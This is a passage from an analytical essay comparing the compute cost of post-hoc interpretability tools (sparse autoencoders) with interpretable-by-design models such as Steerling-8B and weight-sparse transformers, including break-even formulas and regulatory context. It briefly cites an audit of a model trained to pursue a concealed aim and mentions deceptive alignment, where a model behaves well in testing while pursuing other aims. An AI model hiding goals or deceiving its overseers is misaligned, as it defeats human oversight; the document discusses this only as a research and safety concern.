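*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an exercise at Anthropic that tested something closer to that use. The researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and SAEs were among the tools they used. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This is better evidence for SAEs than another benchmark score, because the teams didn't know the aim when they started. It doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed, though, since the successful teams could also search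 the training data.

### Circuits that predict new mistakes

Gao and colleagues' main finding is that weight-sparse transformers have circuits about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. They measured this on 20 simple Python tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the task is to predict whether ".add" or "+=" should follow a variable's name, depending on whether the variable is a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest group of neurons and channels that could still reach a fixed accuracy with everything else held at its average activation, then counted the connections in that group.

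The dense model's circuits in this comparison consisted of raw neurons and channels, which people who interpret dense models generally avoid, and used no SAEs or transcoders. The factor of 16 therefore shows how much sparsity helps relative to a dense model without dictionaries, but not relative to one with a good suite of them. The weight-sparse paper mentions earlier circuits built from SAE latents that had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections, but those came from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio.

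The tests of what the circuits do are more impressive than their size. Disabling only the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance. The researchers also used one circuit to predict errors. When the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, it averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket, and it did. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite error. Dense models of similar capability also made the long-list mistake, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

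Predicting a mistake nobody had seen is much stronger evidence of understanding than labelling behaviour after the fact. But the team read only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. They were confident about how the model closes a string, reasonably confident about the brackets, and presented their account of variable types only as what they believe. The published bracket diagram also omits 59 components. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the omitted components have another 1,217.

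At roughly a researcher-day per circuit, one person would need about a month of working days for all 20 tasks, and the behaviours involved are far simpler than any a developer would worry about. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large, and they acknowledge that some of this behaviour may have no simple description.

### What Steerling's scores measure

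Madsen and colleagues report that 87.6% of Steerling-8B's prediction passes through concepts. The metric takes the three parts of a token's score, adds up their sizes without regard to sign, and gives the share that belongs to concepts:

(|labelled| + |unlabelled|) / (|labelled| + |unlabelled| + |residual|)

This result is weaker than it sounds. The roughly 100,000 unlabelled concepts count in full, although somebody would have to interpret them after training, much like SAE latents. The formula also uses absolute values, so large contributions count even when they cancel each other. Suppose the labelled concepts add 10 to a token's score, the unlabelled ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 2. The metric is then about 90%, but the residual supplies two thirds of the final score of 3. The average doesn't show how often such cancellation happens.

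The other three metrics also have limits. One measures whether labelled and unlabelled concepts carry separate information, and Steerling-8B did better on it than the team had extrapolated from smaller models. For another, a language model judges whether the tokens a concept promotes fit its label, and the average score is 3.77 out of 5. This is the most direct test of whether the model's own concept directions match their labels.

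The third measures how well the model detects labelled concepts in new text, as an average error over all 33,732 of them. The published value is 0.002, but a low error is easy to get because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. If a passage has about eight labels, as the annotator's predictions did on held-out text, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0023. That also rounds to 0.002, so the published value can't show that Steerling-8B does better.

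Madsen and colleagues also ran a study with human annotators. In the first phase, nine people saw lists of words that occur unusually often in passages with a given concept, and tried to name what the words had in common. They gave 303 responses covering 100 concepts, and rated the list as a recognisable concept in 55% of them, borderline in 27% and noise in 17%. In the second phase, eight people rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. The automatically generated labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and labels borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

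The labels are evidently good names for groups of passages. But the word lists came from the annotated corpus, not from Steerling-8B, so the study would have produced the same results if nobody had trained the model. It supports the dictionary of meanings that the model had to learn, but doesn't show how well the model learned it.

### Can training produce only the appearance of legibility?

A loss that rewards readable concepts may produce concepts that researchers can read but that the model doesn't use as described. The model could compute its outputs without them, or the concepts could matter but be mislabeled. Madsen and colleagues give a separate answer to each possibility.

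They answer the first with the architecture, which makes each concept's contribution to a token's score exact. A post-hoc tool can't guarantee that in advance. But exactness alone is weak evidence that the concepts matter, because a module full of random directions would also give an exact breakdown, with a large and useless residual. The evidence has to come from the training pressure against the residual and from measurements such as the 87.6%. The natural check, which Korznikov and colleagues applied to SAEs, would be to fix the concept directions at random, train the rest of the model as usual, and see how far the scores fall.

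The second possibility is concept leakage. In the paper's example, a concept labeled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. Its contribution to the output is still exact, but the label is incomplete. Leakage arises because the ordinary prediction loss rewards a concept for carrying any useful information, whether or not it fits the label. To counter this, Madsen and colleagues start training with the annotator's labels in place of the model's own estimates of which concepts are present, so the later layers learn to use concepts without hidden information. They make this substitution less often as training proceeds so that the model learns to work with its own estimates, but this restores some of the pressure to leak, which the concept loss opposes but doesn't remove.

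The labels also apply to whole passages of 150 tokens or more. The loss is satisfied if a concept appears at any one position in the passage, so it gives the model only indirect guidance about which word expresses the concept.

An exact breakdown of the output also doesn't explain how the transformer below arrived at those concepts. Madsen and colleagues say they aren't claiming the whole model is understandable. If Steerling-8B gives a wrong answer because "chemistry" was strongly active, a user can see that and suppress the concept, but finding out why it was active requires analysing the layers underneath, which are as opaque as a plain model's. Weight-sparse transformers are better suited to answering that question, but their penalty is far higher.

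### Rudin's argument against explaining afterwards

The general case for interpretable designs is older than either of these models. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, mainly about systems that score people for decisions such as bail and credit. She argued that an explanation of such a system is a second model that imitates the first. If the two always agreed, people could replace the original with the explanation, which would be just as good and which they could understand. So the explanation must be wrong about the original in some cases, and a person relying on it can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Even where the two agree, the explanation may reach the same answer in a different way. Rudin added that for tables of meaningful data, such as age and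 number of previous offences, simple models are often as accurate as opaque ones, so there is often no gain in accuracy to justify the risk.

Her last point applies least here. No simple model writes code or translates, and the weight-sparse transformers show how much capability models currently lose when they are made fully legible. Her first point needs changing too. A perfect dictionary for GPT-4 wouldn't make GPT-4 redundant, because someone would still have to run the model to get the activations that the dictionary describes.

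Rudin's worry about unfaithful explanations applies well to SAEs, and splicing even measures how unfaithful they are. But two differences help post-hoc interpretation. Analysts can compute an SAE's reconstruction error at every token, so they can at least see where its description is poor. They can also change a latent and check whether the output changes as predicted, whereas the explanations Rudin had in mind were often fitted only to a system's inputs and outputs.

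Madsen and colleagues update her argument. They call an explanation faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and if training prepared the model for that kind of intervention. Ordinary training does nothing to ensure either condition, which is why hiding a word from a model trained that way can give misleading results. They also object that SAEs trained from different random starting points find different features, which makes any one set of explanations somewhat arbitrary.

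This shows that post-hoc methods lack a guarantee, not that they fail in a given case, and researchers can settle many cases by intervening on the model. The arbitrariness is the more serious complaint, and it still partly applies to Steerling-8B. The model's labelled concepts stay the same from one training run to the next because people fixed them in advance, but its unlabelled concepts aren't fixed this way.

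### Which questions each route can answer

Some questions can be answered using very little of what either route offers. The table lists, for each route, the method that gives a usable answer with the least compute. The right-hand column assumes that a suitable model already exists.

| Question about a model | After training | By design |
|---|---|---|
| Is a concept that I can name present in this text? | Linear probe on one layer | Read the concept's activation in Steerling-8B, if its list includes the concept |
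| Does the model use that concept? | Change the probe's direction and rerun | Read the concept's exact contribution to the output |
| Which words in the prompt mattered? | Remove words and rerun, with some risk of misleading results | Compare with Steerling-8B's learned representation of a missing word |
| Which training passages resemble this answer? | Search the training text with an embedding model | The same kind of search |
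| Which concepts does the model have that nobody listed? | One SAE at a middle layer, with automatic labels | Steerling-8B's unlabelled concepts, which also need labels |
| How exactly does it carry out a simple task? | Transcoders and attribution on single prompts, with gaps | Prune a weight-sparse model and read the circuit |
| How does it carry out a complex task? | Partial accounts of single prompts | No demonstrated method |
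| Is it free of dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of? | No demonstrated method | No demonstrated method |

The first four questions don't require an SAE suite, so answering them for a plain model takes almost no interpretation compute. For example, Steerling-8B's search for similar training passages relies on embeddings from a separate model, and a developer could build the same index for a plain model trained on the same text. On the last question, Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss. The suites whose compute makes up most of f are mainly useful for the fifth question, finding concepts that nobody listed. Steerling-8B offers something fairly similar for that purpose, while weight-sparse models are better suited to the sixth question.

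## How does counting interpretation compute change the penalty?

A developer can use either an SAE suite or Steerling-8B's unlabelled concepts to find concepts that nobody listed. If the developer would accept either, the choice depends on which takes less compute in total.

### Training compute alone

Let C be the compute needed to pretrain a plain model. An interpretable design of equal capability needs kC. Interpreting the plain model afterwards takes another fC, which brings the plain route to C + fC, or (1 + f)C. Dividing the first total by the second gives the adjusted penalty:

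kC / (1 + f)C = k / (1 + f)

C cancels, so the formula works at any scale, as long as k and f describe models of the same size. The two routes take equal compute when k = 1 + f, which makes the ratio 1.

With f = 0.15, the share DeepMind published for Gemma Scope, the break-even k is 1.15. Gao and colleagues put the penalty for weight-sparse transformers far above that, at 100 to 1,000. Dividing by 1.15 leaves 87 to 870, and f would have to be between 99 and 999 to break even. On Gemma 2 9B, training an SAE with 10 million latents at each of the 126 sites would bring f to about 1. With the same number of training tokens, an f of 99 would require roughly a billion latents per SAE.

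The only post-hoc method with an f that large is OpenAI's own bridged sparse model, which would take 100 to 1,000 times the dense model's compute if it had to be equally capable. The adjusted penalty is then between 100/101 and 1,000/1,001, almost exactly 1, because the developer trains a similar sparse model either way.

The adjustment can matter for designs with a small penalty. Suppose a model with a concept module has a 1% higher loss than a plain model trained with the same compute. Nobody has published such a gap for a large model, so this is only an illustration. With the exponent of 0.060 that Madsen and colleagues fitted to plain next-token predictors, k is 1.18, and dividing by 1.15 reduces it to 1.03.

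The conversion also works in reverse. A given f is enough to offset a loss gap of (1 + f)^α − 1:

| Interpretation share, f | Where it comes from | Break-even k | Loss gap it offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | *Qwen-Scope* on Qwen3-8B | 1.001 | 0.006% |
| 0.02 | Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B, one sparsity setting | 1.02 | 0.12% |
| 0.10 | Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B, five settings | 1.10 | 0.57% |
| 0.15 | DeepMind's published share | 1.15 | 0.84% |
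| 0.47 | Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B, five settings | 1.47 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 10 million latents at every site of Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 4.2% |

Most of these gaps are too small for current experiments to detect. Runs in Madsen and colleagues' sweeps could miss their target compute by up to 15%, which equals the whole published share for Gemma Scope.

### Which suite to charge for

On Gemma 2 2B, the design with a 1% loss gap has an adjusted penalty of 1.18/1.47, or 0.80, if the plain route's compute includes all five of Gemma Scope's sparsity settings. The design then needs less compute than the plain route. With only one setting, f is 0.09 and the adjusted penalty is 1.08, so the plain route needs less. On the 9B model, counting one setting instead of five raises the adjusted penalty from 1.07 to 1.16.

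Counting one setting seems fairer, because an interpretable design also has settings to tune, such as the weights on its interpretability losses, and k does not include the trial runs used to tune them.

The penalty also depends on whether fine-tuned versions of a model can share a suite. Suppose a developer releases five versions of one base model and f is 0.15 for a single suite. If each version needs a new suite, f rises to 0.75 and the design with k = 1.18 has a clear advantage, with a result of 0.67. If one suite works for all five, f stays at 0.15 and the result is 1.03 again. The developer could also adapt the first suite to the other four versions. If each adaptation took a tenth of the original compute, which is only a guess, f would be 0.21 and the result 0.98.

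The five versions share both the suite and the pretraining run, so the ratio between the two doesn't change and dividing f by five would be a mistake.

### What to add to the design's side

A comparison at equal compute already counts the compute used by the concept module. Madsen and colleagues add up the operations for the transformer, the labelled concepts and the unlabelled concepts, and use the total to set each model's training budget. A model with the module therefore trains on fewer tokens, or has a smaller transformer, than a plain model with the same budget. Any resulting drop in capability appears in the loss gap, and therefore in k.

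Adding the module's compute again would count it twice. At Steerling-8B's size, the module accounts for about 3% of training compute, so this mistake would raise the adjusted penalty from 1.03 to 1.06 and double the apparent disadvantage. The module needs a separate entry only if researchers compared models with the same transformer and the same number of tokens, because then the interpretable model used more compute.

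The compute spent labelling the training text needs to be added, since the equal-compute comparison leaves it out. For Steerling-8B, labelling takes about 4% of training compute, so a k of 1.18 becomes 1.23 and the adjusted penalty becomes 1.07. With the higher estimate of 6%, the adjusted penalty is 1.09.

SAE latents need labels too. For the 126 SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, training takes 1.3% of pretraining compute, writing labels takes 0.7%, and checking every label by detection takes another 3% with caching. The total as a fraction of pretraining compute, f, is therefore about 0.05. When labels are counted for both the interpretable design and the SAEs, the design's penalty is 1.17, slightly below its original k.

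This comparison depends on model size. Labelling the training text would add about 20% to the training compute of a 1-billion-parameter model, which could be more than a full SAE suite takes. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it would add only 0.3%.

### Adding inference

A widely used model also takes a lot of compute to run. Let I be the compute for inference over a model's lifetime, divided by the compute for its training. Let g be the compute for running interpretation tools alongside the deployed model, as a share of inference compute. If an interpretable design needs k times as much compute for both training and inference, its total is

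kC + kIC = kC(1 + I)

The plain model's total has four parts, for training, interpretation, inference and the tools that run during inference:

C + fC + IC + gIC = C(1 + f + I(1 + g))

Setting the two equal gives the break-even penalty:

k = (1 + f + I(1 + g)) / (1 + I)

which is the same as

k = 1 + (f + gI) / (1 + I)

The second form is easier to understand because the amount above 1 is a weighted average of f and g, with weights 1 and I. The more a developer uses a model, the more its monitoring matters relative to its one-off interpretation.

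The table shows the break-even k for f = 0.15 and several kinds of monitoring on Gemma 2 9B.

| Tools running on every token | g | I = 1 | I = 3 | I = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.075 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| One 131K-latent encoder | 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 16K-latent encoders at all 126 sites | 0.8 | 1.48 | 1.64 | 1.74 |
| 131K-latent encoders at all 126 sites | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

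Without monitoring, the break-even k falls from 1.15 to 1.04 when developers spend three units of compute on inference for each unit on training. Fully monitoring every token would make a design with a k of 4 or 5 competitive, but developers are unlikely to monitor that thoroughly.

### How much inference does a model do?

Developers don't publish I for individual models, but there is some evidence about how companies divide their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference, with a larger share going to R&D in 2024.

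Anthropic's split moved the other way. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use, a ratio of about 0.4, or 0.5 with the estimated cost of free access to Claude included. Anthropic said demand exceeded its compute, so the ratio might have been higher with more capacity.

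Other figures for OpenAI also show less spending on running models than on training them. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue and $19.18 billion for R&D, a ratio of 0.4. Both categories can include more than compute, and the cost of revenue may leave out some use by people who don't pay. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports a projection of $665 billion for training and running models, nearly $440 billion of it for training. If both numbers cover the same years, the ratio of running to training costs is about 0.5.

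To get I from these ratios, we have to divide them by the share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs, the ones that produce released models, because R&D also includes experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Dividing an inference-to-R&D ratio of 0.4 by 0.226 gives an I of about 2, and dividing a ratio of 1 by 0.096 gives about 10.

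That range combines different companies and years, and it could be too high or too low. It measures spending rather than operations, and Denain and Wu note that inference uses a chip's arithmetic units less fully than training does, so a dollar of inference buys fewer FLOP. This makes the range too high. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. If much of a year's inference runs on models trained with the previous year's smaller budget, comparing spending within one year understates I.

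An I of 3 is therefore plausible, and an I of 1 is probably low for a popular model. Without monitoring, the break-even k is 1.05 at I = 2 and 1.01 at I = 10. For a widely used model, an error of a factor of two in f would barely change the result.

Denain and Wu's estimates also affect the choice of denominator for f. If a developer compares interpretation compute with all R&D compute, including experiments, Gemma Scope's 15% falls to roughly 1.5 to 3.5%. The design penalty might not shrink in the same way, because experiments with an interpretable design also need extra compute.

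### Does the penalty apply equally to inference?

The break-even formula assumes that k is the same for training and inference. This is a reasonable reading of Gao and colleagues, who give one range for both in weight-sparse transformers. At k = 100 and I = 3, the adjusted penalty is 96, up from 87 for training alone. Counting inference also separates the bridged route from deploying the sparse model, which otherwise take similar amounts of compute, because the developer using a bridge deploys the dense model. Deploying the sparse model takes 400C in total, about four times the 104C for the bridged route.

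A concept module's penalty should be smaller for inference than for training. Developers usually divide extra training compute between more parameters and more tokens, and only the extra parameters increase the compute needed for inference. In Madsen and colleagues' fits for next-token predictors, the best number of parameters grows as training compute to the power of 0.53 without the module and 0.62 with it. If two models differed only in training compute, the one with 18% more would have 9 to 11% more parameters. Using the lower exponent for the inference penalty raises the break-even training k from 1.04 to about 1.06 at I = 3.

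Steerling-8B's diffusion backbone has a much larger effect. It needs about 64 times as many operations per generated token in the setting used for its benchmarks. If all inference compute went to generation, the total at I = 1 would be about 30 times that of a plain next-token predictor with a suite at f = 0.15. The real ratio would be lower, because reading a prompt doesn't have this penalty.

### If the plain model had to run through its SAE

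So far, the plain model has kept its full capability, because researchers run an SAE beside it without replacing anything. A stricter baseline would be the spliced model, which runs permanently on the SAE's latents.

Let s be the fraction of pretraining compute that the model's performance corresponds to after splicing. A plain model trained with sC would then do equally well, so an interpretable design would need only ksC to match it. The developer has still spent (1 + f)C on the original model and its SAE. The adjusted penalty becomes

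ks / (1 + f)

and the break-even k is (1 + f) / s. For OpenAI's SAE on GPT-4, s was 0.1. That gives a break-even k of 10 if the SAE took a negligible share of compute, or 11.5 if f was 0.15. The k in this formula has to describe designs that match the weaker, spliced model.

The figure of 10 applies only to training compute. Parameter count scales with compute to the power of 0.53, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have about 30% as many parameters. The break-even for inference is therefore about 3.4.

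The capability lost also depends on where the SAE sits. Lieberum and colleagues found that splicing raised the loss more in the residual stream than at the attention or MLP outputs. They suggest this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream, while a single attention or MLP output is only a small part of it. The GPT-4 SAE was in the residual stream, so a break-even k of 10 may be too high for other sites. Adapting the model to its SAE should also reduce the penalty. Chen and colleagues found that it removed 30 to 55% of the increase in loss in their tests. If it did the same for GPT-4, the power law would put the break-even k between about 3 and 5, before counting f.

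Even at s = 0.1, weight-sparse transformers need 9 to 87 times as much compute as the spliced plain model. But they are readable at every layer, while the SAE covers only one. Splicing in an SAE at every layer would reduce s further, and at an s of about 0.01, a design with a k of 100 would need about as much compute as the spliced model. Nobody has measured s for a full set of SAEs. The seven SAEs spliced into Llama-3.1-8B raised its loss so much that the power law can't give a reliable estimate of s.

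A developer would need this baseline only if every answer had to come entirely from the latents. Labelling concepts, tracing circuits and monitoring a model don't require this. Steerling-8B's answers don't come entirely from its latents either, because it adds its residual back before predicting a token. The equivalent for a plain model is to add the SAE's reconstruction error back, which restores the original activations exactly and makes s equal to 1. The stricter baseline would be fair for a concept-module design only if its residual were also removed, which would raise its k.

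### The designs side by side

The table gives the adjusted penalty for several designs, where a value below 1 means the interpretable design needs less compute. The first three rows include 4% for labelling the training text. They start from a k of 1, 1.18 or 2 because the published sweeps are consistent with all three. The inference column assumes no monitoring and the same k as in training, but it excludes labelling, which happens only once.

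| Design | Uninterpreted plain model | f = 0.02 | f = 0.15 | f = 0.15, I = 3 | f = 0.15, run through one SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept module, no loss gap | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.97 | – |
| Concept module, 1% loss gap | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.07 | 1.15 | – |
| Concept module, k = 2 before labelling | 2.08 | 2.04 | 1.81 | 1.95 | – |
| Weight-sparse, k = 100 | 100 | 98 | 87 | 96 | 8.7 |
| Weight-sparse, k = 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 870 | 964 | 87 |

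The choice of baseline determines the outcome only in the first row, where labelling compute is the design's sole penalty and a suite at f = 0.15 more than offsets it.

### Which input matters most?

The adjusted penalty is proportional to k, so a 10% error in k changes the penalty by 10%. It is much less sensitive to f, because f is added to 1 before the division. At f = 0.15, a 10% error in f changes the penalty by about 1.3%.

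The next table starts from the concept module with a 1% loss gap, whose adjusted penalty is 1.07 with labelling included and f = 0.15. Each row changes one input, except the last, which changes g and sets I to 3.

| Input | Range | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gap | 0% to 5% | 0.90 to 2.04 |
| Interpretation share, f | 0.47 to 0.001 | 0.84 to 1.23 |
| Labelling the training text | 0.3% to 20% | 1.03 to 1.23 |
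| Lifetime inference, I | 0 to 10 | 1.07 to 1.17 |
| Scaling exponent, α | 0.060 to 0.050 | 1.07 to 1.10 |
| Monitoring, g, at I = 3 | 6.6 to 0 | 0.20 to 1.15 |

Monitoring has the widest range, but developers can avoid the extreme choice at its upper limit. Of the quantities researchers have to measure, the loss gap matters most. Raising it from 1% to 2% increases the adjusted penalty by about 18%. To offset that, f would have to rise from 0.15 to about 0.36, more than the full Gemma Scope suite takes on Gemma 2 9B.

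For weight-sparse transformers, the uncertainty in k matters even more. Using the highest published f, 0.47, instead of a negligible one would lower the adjusted penalty by about a third, whereas the reported range for k covers a factor of ten.

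## When is the interpreted model the right baseline, and when the plain one?

Dividing by 1 + f assumes that somebody would otherwise have spent f on interpreting the plain model. If a developer was never going to train an SAE, its plain model takes C to train and nothing to interpret, so the adjusted penalty uses a baseline that the developer would never have built. The right baseline therefore depends on who is choosing and what they would do if the interpretable design didn't exist.

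### The case for charging the plain model

Someone who wants a model they can understand can either train an interpretable design or train an opaque model and then interpret it, and a fair comparison counts everything each route needs. Madsen and colleagues describe the usual practice as training the strongest opaque model possible and then trying to explain it. The usual comparison counts only the compute for training that model, so it compares an understood model with one that nobody understands.

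The omission is easy to miss because the two amounts appear in different places. The paper that introduces a design reports its extra training compute, which readers call a tax. SAE compute comes out of another team's budget, and most teams never publish it. A reader who sees an 18% penalty for the design and no figure for the SAEs will tend to assume the missing figure is zero.

The argument works only if both routes deliver the same thing. Barez and colleagues propose five tests that could check this: whether a method identifies the right components, how much of the behaviour it accounts for, whether its findings hold when the random seed or phrasing changes, whether changing the components changes the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. Nobody has published scores on all five for an SAE suite and an interpretable design of equal capability.

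Until somebody does, f measures the compute for a suite, which may be more or less than the compute for what the design provides. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, so a user who needs the rest would have to use more compute, and even that might not be enough. A user who only wants to detect one known concept can train a probe, and f is then close to zero.

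### What a developer should choose and what it will choose

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines the "tax" as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one, so the plain baseline is part of the definition. Understanding a model is not the same as aligning it, but the same reasoning applies to interpretability.

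Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes two ways to deal with the tax. Developers can be brought to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate, or the tax can be reduced, by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or making existing ones easier to align. The distinction matters here because a developer committed to understanding its model faces a different choice from one that doesn't care.

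Let v be the most compute a developer would spend on understanding its model, as a share of pretraining compute. The developer has three options:

- a plain model that nobody interprets, which takes 1 unit of compute
- a plain model with post-hoc interpretation, which takes 1 + f
- an interpretable design, which takes k

If the last two give the same understanding, the design is the best choice only when k is below both 1 + f and 1 + v. The break-even penalty is therefore

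k = 1 + min(f, v)

A committed developer would spend more on understanding the model than the suite takes, so v is larger than f and the formula gives the familiar 1 + f. An indifferent developer would spend nothing, so v is zero, the break-even k is 1, and the design has to match the plain model. If a developer would spend 5% on understanding and a suite takes 15%, the break-even k is 1.05, because the developer wouldn't train the suite.

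Persuasion and regulation raise v, while research lowers k or f. The tax on an understood model is the smaller of k − 1 and f. For a concept module with a 1% loss gap, k − 1 is 0.23 with labelling included. An SAE suite with f = 0.15 is below that, so the tax is 0.15 and a developer committed to having an understood model would train the SAEs. Better SAE methods would lower this tax, but they would also make interpretable designs look less competitive.

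markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes. If alignment takes away no performance, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and if it takes away all performance, alignment is functionally impossible. At the first extreme the choice of baseline would hardly matter. Madsen and colleagues place their design near it, and dispute the assumption that interpretability is a tax at all. But even if the penalty is as small and fixed as they report, the extra compute grows in proportion to the training run. A k of 1.18 would add 18% to every run, however large.

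### Does anyone have to interpret a model?

A laboratory that never interprets its models can put all its compute into capability, and adding the compute for a hypothetical SAE suite to its model's total doesn't slow the laboratory down. In a race, an interpretable design still has to compete with that plain model. People who favour the adjusted baseline can reply that law, customers or company policy may require plain models to be interpreted before they reach the market, but the published rules only weakly support this reply.

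The European Union has some of the most detailed rules for AI developers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called one chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

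Signatories commit to evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art". The Code's examples include benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do harm, but not interpretability. Its examples of safety measures include transparency into a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), which can be read without an SAE.

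Other parts of the Code come closer by listing a lack of appropriate explainability or transparency as a possible source of risk and by requiring developers to justify in detail why the risks from their model are acceptable. Evidence from inside the model could support that justification but apparently isn't required. When a developer wants to use one of its earlier models as a safe point of comparison, the Code assumes the developer has sufficient visibility into that model because it built it.

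Outside evaluators get more access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code as giving them adequate access, for example to activations and gradients. They could use this to train SAEs, but that would be their decision, and the compute might come from their budget.

This could change without new legislation. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, so regulators might come to expect interpretability if it proves better than behavioural tests at finding dangerous behaviour.

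The European Commission says the chapter is also relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At the current penalty for weight-sparse transformers, training one as capable as GPT-3 would take at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the presumption would apply to a model far weaker than those the rule was written for.

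Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had no federal regulations on AI safety, although 38 states had adopted transparency or safety measures. A transparency measure may require only that a company publish its safety practices. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favoured such rules, and in *The urgency of interpretability* (2025) he called for faster research and light-touch regulation. According to *Dario Amodei — The Urgency of Interpretability*, a set of notes on the essay, he thought it too early for governments to mandate an "AI MRI", a scan of a model's internals for problems.

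Amodei has since asked for stronger government powers, as the title of Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) indicates. A developer whose model might be blocked could have good reason to look for evidence inside it, but a competitor could respond to the same incentive with behavioural tests alone.

Some experts doubt that customers or regulators need to insist on interpretability. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told VentureBeat that many of the most effective safety techniques, such as filtering a model's responses, don't require opening up the model. He also said that what matters for most technologies is whether they perform reliably in real conditions, not whether people fully understand them. But Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural methods aren't robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and testing while pursuing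 other aims. Kapoor's argument seems right for failures visible in a model's answers. It is weaker for hidden aims, though neither interpretability route can yet rule those out.

### Interpretation can wait

Post-hoc interpretation has another advantage that the formula leaves out. A developer can wait until the model exists, interpret only the version it releases, and investigate a single behaviour. An interpretable design imposes its penalty from the start, on every training run. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, hisku's essay in favour of interpretable designs, concedes that a developer who builds in an architectural constraint finds out only later how much capability the constraint takes away.

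Suppose a developer needs R full-size training runs to produce one model worth releasing, and will interpret that model with probability q. The interpretable route takes RkC. The plain route is expected to take RC + qfC. They are equal when

k = 1 + qf / R

With f = 0.15, three runs and an even chance of interpreting the result, the break-even k falls from 1.15 to 1.025.

Waiting also carries a risk. hisku argues that misalignment develops during training, so by the time anyone analyses the finished model, the problem is already there and may be hard to detect. If post-hoc interpretation fails, a developer committed to understanding its model would have to train an interpretable one after all. Let u be the probability of that, and assume that the interpretable design would have worked. For a single run, the plain route is then expected to take (1 + f + uk)C, and the break-even penalty is

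k = (1 + f) / (1 − u)

A 10% chance of failure raises it from 1.15 to 1.28. Nobody has a good estimate of u, and the formula favors the design too much because it ignores the chance that the design fails too. But a developer who can't release a model without understanding it should be willing to spend some extra compute on an approach that is more likely to work.

As hisku notes, developers can tune an interpretability term in the loss, apply it to selected layers or phase it in during training, which they can't do with a hard architectural constraint. If they see the penalty rising, they can therefore relax the term partway through training, though this makes the model less readable.

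### Shared suites, research tools and later analysis

A researcher who downloads Gemma Scope spends no compute on training it. If that makes f zero for everyone except Google DeepMind, then the training penalty is also zero for anyone who downloads the sparse models that Gao and colleagues released, along with the circuits they found. For a user choosing between two public models, both amounts are already spent, and only the compute for running and analysing the models differs. A society or an industry adding up its total compute would still count each amount once.

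The existing suites also contain much more than one developer needs, because their builders wanted to support many kinds of research. The comparison should count only the least compute that answers the developer's question. This objection is correct, but it also applies to k, since the OpenAI team prioritized research speed over efficiency. The adjusted penalty is much more sensitive to k than to f.

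Interpretable designs also need analysis after training. Gao and colleagues had to prune their weight-sparse models to get circuits that people could read. They tuned the pruning separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time, or 5,120 runs per model for all 20 tasks. A researcher still had to remove leftover nodes by hand, and in the more complex circuits some concepts remained spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

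Let f_d be the compute for analysing the interpretable design, again as a share of the plain model's pretraining compute. The adjusted penalty becomes

(k + f_d) / (1 + f)

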